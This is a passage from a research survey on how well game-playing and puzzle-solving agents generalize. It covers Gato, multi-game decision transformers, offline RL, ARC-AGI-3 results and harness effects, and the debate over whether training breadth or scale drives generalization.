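| DeepMind Control Suite (simulated bodies and machines) | 110 | 18% |
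| Atari | 79 | 20% |
| BabyAI (written instructions in a grid world) | 46 | 9% |
| Meta-World (simulated robot arm) | 45 | 9% |
| Modular RL (walking bodies with different limbs) | 38 | 8% |
| Procgen | 16 | 5% |
| Five smaller domains, including block stacking | 8 | 7% |

The remaining 15% or so was text and images. The control recordings alone came to 63 million episodes and 1.5 trillion tokens.

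Gato's 604 tasks come from only about a dozen domains, and some of the tasks are closely related. The Control Suite, for example, counts four times, once with physical measurements as input, once with images, and twice with randomized physics. Still, no earlier agent in this history came close to Gato's range of domains.

### Scores on the trained tasks

To score Gato, Reed and colleagues put random play at 0% and the specialist at 100%, and averaged 50 episodes per task. Gato reached at least 50% on more than 450 tasks, which is about three quarters of the control tasks. (The paper gives the total as 604, but captioning an image has no score of this kind.)

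In Meta-World, Gato exceeded 50% of the expert score on 44 of 45 tasks and 80% on 35, but it exceeded 90% on only three. It exceeded 50% on 21 of the 30 standard Control Suite tasks. It matched or beat the average human score in 23 Atari games.

A score of 50% can reflect very different play. In a game where random play earns 0 points and the specialist earns 1,000, it means 500 points, which could come from respectable play or from runs that always end at the same obstacle. The count also covers only tasks in the training data, and the paper does not report familiar and unseen levels separately, so an agent could pass the threshold in a Procgen game without generalizing to new levels.

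Sharing one network among many domains apparently reduced performance. When Reed and colleagues trained a network of Gato's size on Atari alone, it beat the average human in 44 of the 51 standard games, and in the other seven the specialists had been below human level too. They suggest that a larger Gato might close this gap, but the Atari-only network also spent all its training on Atari, which could help explain its better results. A network with only 79 million parameters, trained only on Meta-World, succeeded 96.6% of the time across all 50 tasks.

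The earlier IMPALA paper (2018), by contrast, reported positive transfer on DMLab-30, a set of 30 DeepMind Lab tasks. Training one agent on all the tasks together gave better results than training a separate agent for each. The tasks share a first-person view and a set of controls, so skills such as moving around a room are useful in many of them, whereas Atari games have less in common. Both comparisons tested agents only on tasks they had trained on.

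### Learning four held-out tasks

To test Gato on new tasks, Reed and colleagues removed all data for four tasks from its training:

- In the Control Suite task, the agent swings a pole on a cart until the pole stands upright.
- In the Meta-World task, a robot arm assembles two parts.
- In the DeepMind Lab task, the agent collects apples in the right order, green ones before the gold one.
- In the Atari game Boxing, the agent fights an opponent seen from above.

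In early trials, giving Gato a demonstration at the start of the sequence did not significantly improve its performance in new environments. Ideally, the demonstration alone would have been enough for it to do a new task. One likely reason it didn't help is that Gato's context holds only 1,024 tokens. A single observation with images can take more than a hundred, so the context may hold fewer than ten time steps of a demonstration.

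Reed and colleagues used fine-tuning instead. For each task, they drew random sets of 1,000, 100, 10, 5, 3 and 1 episodes from a specialist's 2,000 best. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on each set for 10,000 training steps, and repeated the procedure with three different draws. The fine-tuning was also imitation, so the test measures how many demonstrations the network needs when a specialist for the new task already exists.

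They also compared four kinds of pretraining: all the data, only data from the same domain as the new task, only text and images, and none. Because each comparison required a new network, they used a smaller version of Gato with 364 million parameters. The table summarizes the results, which the paper presents as graphs.

| New task | All data | Same domain only | Text and images only |
|---|---|---|---|
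| Pole on a cart | Best | Second best | No better than no pretraining |
| Assembly | Best, by a small margin | Close second | Worse than no pretraining |
| Ordered apples | Near the maximum | Near the maximum | Better than no pretraining |
| Boxing | No benefit | No benefit | No benefit |

Data from other domains clearly helped with the pole task, helped a little with assembly, and made no visible difference in the apple task. Pretraining on DeepMind Lab alone brought the apple score close to its maximum of 19. Text and images helped only in the apple task, perhaps because its 3D rooms look somewhat like photographs. In the pole and assembly tasks, the agent receives physical measurements, so knowledge of images did not help.

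In Boxing, the network trained from random weights seemed to do better than any pretrained one. Reed and colleagues suspect that the game looks too different from the rest of the data. Pretraining only on other Atari games didn't help either, so the large amount of non-Atari data can't fully explain the result.

The experiment covers only four tasks, and in each case Gato had trained on other tasks from the same domain. It therefore tests how much broad training helps with a new task in a familiar domain. Testing a new domain would require, for example, removing all Atari data from training and then fine-tuning on an Atari game. The scores are also somewhat inflated, because the experimenters evaluated each network every 100 training steps and reported its best smoothed result. Achieving this in ordinary use would require testing many versions of the agent on the task.

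### Stacking blocks with new shapes

The robot experiments tested two kinds of novelty. In the first test, a real robot arm had to stack a red block on a blue one and ignore a green one. The blocks came in five sets of three, with shapes that were absent from Gato's training. Gato had learned from 387,000 successful episodes in simulation and about 15,000 on the real robot.

Without fine-tuning, Gato did about as well as an earlier agent trained only on stacking. On three of the five sets, Gato succeeded in 24.5%, 50.5% and 66.5% of attempts, compared with 23%, 39.3% and 66% for the earlier agent. Both agents handled new shapes reasonably well, so there is little sign that learning hundreds of other tasks helped Gato with stacking, though it did no harm.

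Fine-tuning on ten demonstration episodes with the test shapes improved Gato enough for it to match the expert that had produced them, and with 100 or 1,000 episodes it did better than the expert. In simulation, the larger versions of Gato needed fewer episodes than the smaller ones, and the 79-million-parameter version was clearly the worst.

The second test changed the goal from putting the red block on the blue one, as in all of the training data, to putting the blue block on the green one. Reed and colleagues spent 2 hours and 45 minutes recording 500 demonstrations of the new task, then fine-tuned Gato on them and some simulated examples. Gato then succeeded 60% of the time, while an agent trained from scratch on the new demonstrations succeeded once in 200 attempts. That agent usually moved towards the blue block but almost never produced a stable stack.

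Gato benefited greatly from pretraining, but its pretraining data already included examples of the same arm picking up and placing blocks. The experiment included no network pretrained on stacking alone, so it can't show whether the other domains contributed anything.

An experiment in the paper's appendix makes that comparison for the simulated test with new shapes. The version pretrained only on stacking did best overall, ahead of the version pretrained on everything. A version pretrained only on Control Suite data also beat the full version when there was a lot of fine-tuning data. Reed and colleagues conclude that Gato, at its current size, can trade some generality for faster learning in one domain.

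### Learning new Atari games

In *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) ran a larger test than the one on Boxing alone. They trained one network on recordings of 41 Atari games and held back five: Alien, Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Space Invaders and Star Gunner.

The recordings came from DQN agents at every stage of their training, and contained 4.1 billion steps of both good and bad play. A network that simply imitated them would imitate the bad play too. Lee and colleagues therefore also trained it to predict the *return*, the total reward still to come. During play, the network first picks a return and then picks an action that fits it. To favour good play, they pick the return *R* according to

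log *P*(*R*) + κ · (*R* − *R*<sub>low</sub>) / (*R*<sub>high</sub> − *R*<sub>low</sub>)

where *P*(*R*) is the network's own estimate, κ is 10, and returns range from −20 to 100. Suppose the network considers a return of 20 a hundred times as likely as a return of 80. The second term multiplies the odds in favour of 80 by *e*<sup>5</sup>, or about 148, so the network becomes about one and a half times as likely to aim for 80. It still rarely aims for returns that it considers almost impossible.

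The largest version, with 200 million parameters, averaged 126% of human level on the 41 training games, leaving out the highest and lowest quarters of scores. The recordings it was trained on averaged 101%. Separate agents, each trained on a single game, still scored higher. The tests did not use sticky actions, but the network chose its actions partly at random, which would also disrupt a memorized sequence.

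Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of the network for each new game, using 1% of that game's recordings. (The paper gives this as a million steps in one place and about 500,000 in another.) Their network did better than the other pretrained networks on all five games, and larger versions adapted better than smaller ones.

All the pretrained networks also did better than one trained from scratch on the same small sample with conservative Q-learning (CQL). Comparing CQL with and without pretraining is fair, and shows that the other 41 games helped. The main network used a different method, and the paper reports no version of it trained from scratch, so its advantage over CQL from scratch combines the effects of pretraining and a better method. Lee and colleagues also did not vary the number of pretraining games, so it is unclear whether 41 were necessary.

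Mandi, Abbeel and James (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning*, compared pretraining on five games with pretraining on ten and found little benefit from either. Their agents learned by playing rather than from recordings. After pretraining, they trained on each of five new games for 100,000 steps, and agents trained from scratch were competitive with them overall. One set of weights pretrained on ten games gave a clear advantage in Assault but did worse than training from scratch in Ms. Pac-Man and Beam Rider. Keeping only the image-processing layers and resetting the rest made little difference.

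The amount of pretraining probably explains part of the disagreement. Mandi and colleagues pretrained for a million steps in total, about 100,000 for each of ten games, while the recordings of Lee and colleagues contained 100 million steps per game. An agent that has barely learned the old games has little to transfer. Learning by playing is also harder than learning from recordings, which already contain the rewards that a playing agent has to find. These differences make it impossible to attribute the better result to the larger number of games.

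The Boxing result is still hard to explain, because Gato's Atari specialists were strong and its pretraining was long. Boxing may be an unusual game, or the network trained from scratch may have learned most of what it needed from a few expert demonstrations. A useful test would pretrain one method on 5, 10, 20 and 40 games, keeping the total amount of play constant, and fine-tune each resulting model on the same new games.

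### Fine-tuning and meta-reinforcement learning

Mandi and colleagues tested whether agents adapt better to new tasks after meta-reinforcement learning or after ordinary multi-task training followed by fine-tuning. The multi-task agents matched or outperformed the meta-trained ones in all three settings. The study also covers a broad range of generalization, from new levels to new tasks to new games.

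In one CoinRun experiment, agents trained on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels and then practiced for two million steps on each of 20 new ones. Fine-tuning worked best at every training-set size, and agents that had trained on more levels benefited more from it. More training levels therefore help both agents tested zero-shot and agents that can keep learning. The meta-learning method RL² did not improve on the new levels.

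The second setting was RLBench, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm with cameras. Each agent trained on 10 tasks and then had to learn an eleventh, with a reward only for success. Even without demonstrations of the new task, fine-tuned agents did much better than agents starting from scratch.

Mandi and colleagues also tested the ordinary agents zero-shot on five of these tasks. The agents had succeeded on 61% to 69% of attempts in training.

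| New task | Zero-shot success |
|---|---|
| Push a button | 63% |
| Pick up a cup | 36% |
| Turn on a lamp | 3% |
| Take the lid off a saucepan | 0% |
| Pick up and lift a block | 0% |

Performance differed sharply between the averaged tasks. An agent trained on ten other tasks could already push a button, which requires little more than reaching for the right object, but it never lifted a saucepan lid.

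PEARL, another meta-learning method, adapted to buttons of new colours but not to new tasks. Mandi and colleagues think this is because the ten training tasks looked so different that the agent could always recognize the current one from the image and never had to work out from experience what to do. If so, making tasks more varied can remove the need to learn to adapt. AdA's tasks, by contrast, looked alike and had hidden rules.

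Mandi and colleagues acknowledge that 10 tasks or games may be too few for an agent to learn how best to adapt, so their result concerns which method works better with few tasks. AdA, which was trained on millions of tasks, learned to adapt well without changing its weights.

### Recorded play compared with live training

Gato and the network of Lee and colleagues both learned from recorded play, which may prepare an agent less well for new levels than playing does. Mediratta, You and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, using Procgen and WebShop, a simulated shopping website where the agent follows written instructions. They trained agents on recordings collected from a limited number of levels or instructions and tested them on new ones.

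Three approaches that learn from recordings did worse on new levels than reinforcement learning with live play: offline reinforcement learning, which uses the recorded rewards; transformers trained to predict sequences; and plain imitation. Imitation, the simplest of the three and the one Gato uses, generalized better than the other two when the recordings covered many levels.

Mediratta and colleagues also found that increasing the variety of the recordings improved performance on new levels more than increasing their volume. An agent trained on ten thousand episodes from ten thousand levels should therefore do better on new levels than one trained on the same number from two hundred. This agrees with the experiments on live training. It also separates the effects of variety and volume, which those experiments often could not do because an agent that plays new levels also generates new data.

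Agents trained on recordings probably do worse partly because they make mistakes on new levels, and recordings of a competent player rarely show how to recover from them. An agent that learns by playing makes those mistakes in training. Park (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, reports that offline agents often fail because their policies generalize poorly to states outside the recordings, and that worse play can be more useful if it covers more states. Lee and colleagues likewise got better results by training on all their recordings than on only the best tenth. Gato's designers removed the weaker episodes, which improves imitation but reduces the range of states covered.

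*Generalization in offline RL* (2026) argues that the structure of a method's pessimism (its caution about actions the recordings do not cover) matters more than the amount.

### The 2022 dispute over scale

Gato's release set off a public argument about what remained to be done. Nando de Freitas, one of its developers, declared on Twitter that AI was "all about scale now" and that "The Game is Over!" Besides larger networks, his list of remaining work included safety, efficiency, faster sampling, better memory, more kinds of input and innovative data. The Gato paper, which he co-wrote, makes a similar but calmer prediction that enlarging and refining the same basic approach can produce a useful general-purpose agent.

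The psychologist Gary Marcus replied within days in *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*. He accepted that Gato did things no earlier system had done, but argued that a strategy that solves some problems will not necessarily solve the rest. He pointed to strange errors in Gato and other systems of the time, such as an image generator that could not reliably draw a red cube on top of a blue one. In his view, such errors had persisted since critics described them in 1988, despite enormous growth in data and networks, and overcoming them would require ideas from the study of human thought. He also quoted Murray Shanahan of DeepMind, who saw "very little in Gato" to suggest that scale alone would lead to human-level generalization.

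Gato's results support de Freitas on the benefit of larger networks. With the same amount of training data, larger versions scored higher on the trained tasks and needed fewer demonstrations to learn to stack new shapes. Lee and colleagues found that larger networks also did better on new Atari games. But three network sizes are a weak basis for extrapolation. The experiments that compared kinds of pretraining used only one size, so they cannot show whether a larger Gato would have gained more from training on other domains, which the argument for one general agent depends on.

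Marcus's examples show that systems of 2022 were unreliable, but they are not evidence about what larger systems would do. Most of them also concern images and language, so they have little bearing on whether training on one game helps an agent play another. Shanahan's objection fits the evidence better, since Gato's strongest results are for tasks it was trained on.

Jack of All Trades (JAT), an openly released model from 2024, kept Gato's approach of training one transformer on recorded play, images and text. DeepMind's SIMA 2 instead starts from a language model that already contains broad knowledge of the world, so its training on games does not have to supply that knowledge.

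## Whether the findings carry over to agents built on language models

Most agents in the older experiments began with random weights. A CoinRun agent had to learn from its training levels that obstacles kill and that a certain button makes the character jump. An agent built on a language model starts with knowledge from huge amounts of text and usually images, so it may need far less practice to play a new game. By September 2026, the best language model could solve unfamiliar puzzle games in fewer moves than a typical person. But its developer does not publish its training data, so the result doesn't show how many games or tasks the model needed to train on.

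### Prior knowledge as a substitute for more levels

CoinRun agents trained on 4,000 levels still did worse on new levels than on familiar ones, and some Procgen games took up to 10,000 training levels to close the gap. The agents used those levels partly to learn things a pretrained model may already know, such as how to recognize objects. In Obstacle Tower, agents trained on two styles of artwork did much worse with a third. A model that has seen pictures of thousands of doors would probably recognize a door in a new style, so it should need fewer training levels.

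*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) tests a version of this idea, though not with agents that play unseen games. The experimenters trained models on chess, web text and SMILES, a notation that writes molecules as text. They withheld the training signal for one skill, such as king safety in chess, and restored it later. By then, the chess models had not reached the required level of skill, but general training had reduced the further training they needed to learn the withheld skill.

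Once a model's general predictions were as good as those of a model trained on the skill all along, it needed 30% as much data as an untrained model to learn the skill in chess, 24% in web text, and 38% in SMILES. Each further logit of general progress on the study's scale reduced the data needed by a factor of about ten in chess and web text and four in SMILES.

These models learned a chess skill after general training on chess, so the study doesn't show that reading about the world helps with an unfamiliar game. Gato's results are a reason to doubt that it does, since pretraining on text and images alone helped with only one of four held-out tasks, though the network was small by current standards.

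### SIMA 2 in games held out of training

DeepMind tested its Gemini-based agent, SIMA 2, in whole games it had not been trained on. *SIMA 2* (2025) reports that the agent significantly outperformed its predecessor, SIMA 1, in both ASKA and MineDojo, a research version of Minecraft, and completed non-trivial tasks where SIMA 1 struggled. DeepMind's researchers judge that its initial ability to generalize is approaching that of a person playing such a game for the first time.

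This is a harder test than giving an agent new levels of a familiar game. But Gemini was very likely trained on a lot of text about Minecraft, which players have written about for well over a decade. That training may have covered what to do in the game, leaving SIMA 2 to work out only how to do it with the controls. This would be useful in practice, but it would make Minecraft less new to SIMA 2 than an unseen maze was to an agent that started from random weights. Comparing two generations of agent also does not show how many training games either one needed.

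### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 avoids much of this problem by using games that nobody has written about. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report from the foundation that runs the benchmark, describes a plan to build hundreds of new environments that test exploration, planning, memory and the ability to find a goal. The version released in March 2026 has 135 games. According to *Schema* (2026), 25 are public, 55 are semi-private games that only the organizers run, and 55 are for a competition.

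Each game is a turn-based puzzle on a 64-by-64 grid. The player receives no instructions and has to discover what the actions do and what counts as winning. Later levels combine the same mechanics in harder ways. A model's weights stay fixed, but the model can use what it learned on one level when it plays the next, much as AdA used its earlier trials.

The score depends on both the levels a model completes and how many actions it takes, including those it spends exploring. If a game has *L* levels and the model completes the first *k*, its score is

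min( Σ *l* , Σ *l* · min(1.15, (*h*<sub>l</sub> / *a*<sub>l</sub>)²) ) / (1 + 2 + … + *L*)

Both sums run over the completed levels, from *l* = 1 to *k*. Here *h*<sub>l</sub> is the human baseline number of actions on level *l*, and *a*<sub>l</sub> is the number the model takes. Suppose a model completes the first three levels of a five-level game and takes twice as many actions as the human baseline on each. It gets a quarter of the credit for each of those levels, so its score is (1 + 2 + 3) × 0.25 / 15, or 10%. If it had matched the human baseline on them, it would have scored 40%.

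The table gives the best score at release and some later scores. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game and controls what information is kept between moves.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Official | 0.50% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | Official | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
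| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | Not stated | 100.00% |

The first figure comes from a revised version of *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark. At launch, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* (2026) reported only 0.25% for Opus 4.6 and a top score of 0.37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The difference is probably due to a change in scoring. The Decoder describes a human baseline set by the second-best of ten first-time players, while ARC Prize now uses the median of the players who finished the level. The newer baseline is easier to match, but the change is far too small to explain the later rise.

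ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports the jump to 30.16%, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the two scores for Astra. With the Provider Adapter harness and the longest reasoning setting, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

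ARC Prize now reports a more all-or-nothing pattern, in which a leading model that works out a game's rules generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected models to still need more exploration than people even in games they solved.

Models from other companies soon caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* for November lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. Other models did far worse, including Grok 4.7 at 10.05%. Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on the older ARC-AGI-2, which has static puzzles, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. So a model can be good at static puzzles and still do badly in games where it must discover the rules by acting. ARC Prize does not state which harness produced these figures, and some of the differences may come from the harness.

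### Possible causes of the rise

Much of the improvement on ARC-AGI-3 may have come from broader training, but it could also have come from better memory, longer reasoning, larger models or practice on similar puzzles. Outsiders cannot tell these causes apart without knowing what the models trained on.

An agent's memory set-up clearly affects its score. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes a model saves, while the Provider Adapter harness also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Astra scored 62.7% with the first and 99.9% with the second, with no change to the model or its training. AdA's ability to adapt likewise depended on its memory. A low score can therefore come from a poor memory set-up, even if the model's training was highly varied.

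OpenAI had made this complaint in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with the two settings on. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) compares OpenAI's score of 38.3% with the official 7.8%. The increase is nearly fivefold, so OpenAI's "tripled" apparently refers to a higher starting score.

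François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts general-purpose settings available to every customer, but not a harness built for the benchmark. An earlier test shows why. With a hand-crafted harness, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game that the harness's designers knew, but 0% on an unfamiliar one, where the strategies they had built into the harness did not help.

Practice on similar puzzles is harder to rule out. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public. The company could have trained it on puzzles of that type without using the test games. Anthropic has not explained the improvement, and ARC Prize attributes it to stronger logical reasoning.

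Results on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles by Guanghan Ning, suggest that Opus 5's gain over Opus 4.8 on ARC-AGI-3 was narrower than it looked. Opus 5 improved much less on Witness, where its score of 43.4 was a statistical tie with Fable 5 and Kimi K3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in an unusual way. Ning thinks this looks like the result of training on data from the genre, although his benchmark cannot identify what data Anthropic used.

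The pattern resembles the earlier results, in which agents played new levels well until something changed that had stayed constant in training. But it comes from one model, and later models have scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3. Near-perfect scores on new games are hard to explain by memorized solutions alone. They are easier to explain if the models also had a lot of practice at discovering rules in puzzle games, and discovering rules would still be a general skill within that genre.

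### Training language models on games and puzzles

Controlled studies avoid the problem of secret training data by taking an existing model, training it further on known games, and measuring what changes. *SPIRAL* (2025) uses two-player language games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. *Stratagem* (2026), which builds on this method, describes its steps:

1. The program picks a game.
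2. Two copies of the current model play each other.
3. The winner receives a reward of 1 and the loser −1, or both receive 0 for a draw.
4. The program updates the model to make successful play more likely, with a separate adjustment for each player's role.

*SPIRAL* reports consistent improvements over the original models, both in games and on reasoning tests. Training against a fixed opponent failed, while self-play kept improving the model because the opponent improved too. The XLand agents also needed tasks that matched their current ability, so in both cases suitable difficulty mattered as well as the number of games.

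In *SPIRAL*, language models trained on a few games improved on reasoning tests, which is much broader transfer than between similar levels. But the models had already learned about mathematics and logic from text, so the games may have taught them to use that knowledge more carefully rather than teaching a general skill from nothing. A randomly initialized CoinRun agent has no such knowledge, so these results cannot show that agents like it need fewer training levels than earlier work found.

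*Play to Generalize* (2025) trains a model that handles text and images on two games. In Snake, two models each control a snake, and a model wins if the other's snake dies. In Rotation, the model sees a pair of images that differ by a known angle of rotation, then has to work out the angle for another pair. The games are meant to exercise competitive decision-making and spatial reasoning, so they differ more from each other than two CoinRun levels do.

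*REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger collection, with more than 100 puzzle generators covering subjects such as algebra, logic, geometry and common games. Each generator can produce almost unlimited problems at an adjustable difficulty, and a program checks the answers. In this report's terms, the collection has breadth in tasks across the generators and breadth in levels within each one. Stojanovski and colleagues report that it works for training as well as testing, and that leading models of the time struggled with the harder settings.

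*RLVE* (2025) goes further, with 400 environments. In some, the model does by hand what a program does better, such as sorting a list. These are meant to make the model practise breaking up a problem, checking its work and backtracking, which should help with other tasks. Neither the size of this collection nor that of XLand's, with its 700,000 games, shows how many environments a model needs.

### Chollet and Mechanize on breadth

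Chollet gave a reason to distrust broad training before most of the older experiments were finished. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of generalizing to those tasks. Designers who can supply unlimited knowledge or practice can produce high skill at any number of tasks in a system with little or no ability to generalize.

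On this view, the agent learned inefficiently, because it needed 64,000 training mazes before it played new ones as well as familiar ones. Training it on more mazes would improve its play but not its ability to learn something else. Success across many tasks is not enough to show generality if the designers trained the agent on all of them.

Chollet's definition also makes the 2026 success harder to interpret. ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions a model takes in a game, but not the practice it had before. Astra learned the games quickly, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how much it had already trained on similar ones. Its 62.7% run also cost about $475 per game, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one completed.

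ARC Prize itself does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence, and notes that its games have fixed rules and clear endings. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that a definition tied so closely to one class of puzzle may measure only aptitude for those puzzles.

In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (2025), Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil of Mechanize draw nearly the opposite lesson about breadth. They agree that reinforcement learning on a few specialized tasks produces brittle skill, but argue that the remedy is to train on thousands of varied environments. GPT-3 could attempt many new tasks from a few examples because it had trained on a vast range of text, and they expect broad reinforcement learning to produce the same flexibility. Mechanize builds training environments, so it stands to benefit if AI developers agree.

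By one estimate, training a model on tasks with a computing budget as large as that for pretraining would use about 10,000 years' worth of tasks, measured by how long people would need to do them. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems, which would take a person about six years at five minutes each. A thousand times as much computation would require about 6,000 years of tasks, which the estimate rounds up to allow for uncertainty. The calculation does not show how many tasks a model needs in order to generalize.

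The older experiments partly support Barnett and colleagues. AdA did better when trained on a larger pool of tasks, and it learned to adapt to new rules within a few attempts. This also counts against a strict reading of Chollet's argument, because broad training improved how quickly AdA learned as well as what it could already do. But AdA's improvement was confined to XLand, and going from 10 to 45 tasks in Meta-World made little difference.

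The content of the environments may therefore matter more than their number. In *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should add new sets of rules, rather than only more tasks under the same rules. They warn that agents trained only on more tasks under the same rules remain brittle when the interface or the dynamics change.

Mechanize mainly proposes having models reproduce existing software from detailed specifications, with a program checking that the copy behaves exactly like the original. This would supply a huge number of tasks, but most would involve the same kind of work. Barnett and colleagues themselves doubt that it would be enough to automate all labour, because a model could become an excellent programmer and still be poor at management or planning outside software.
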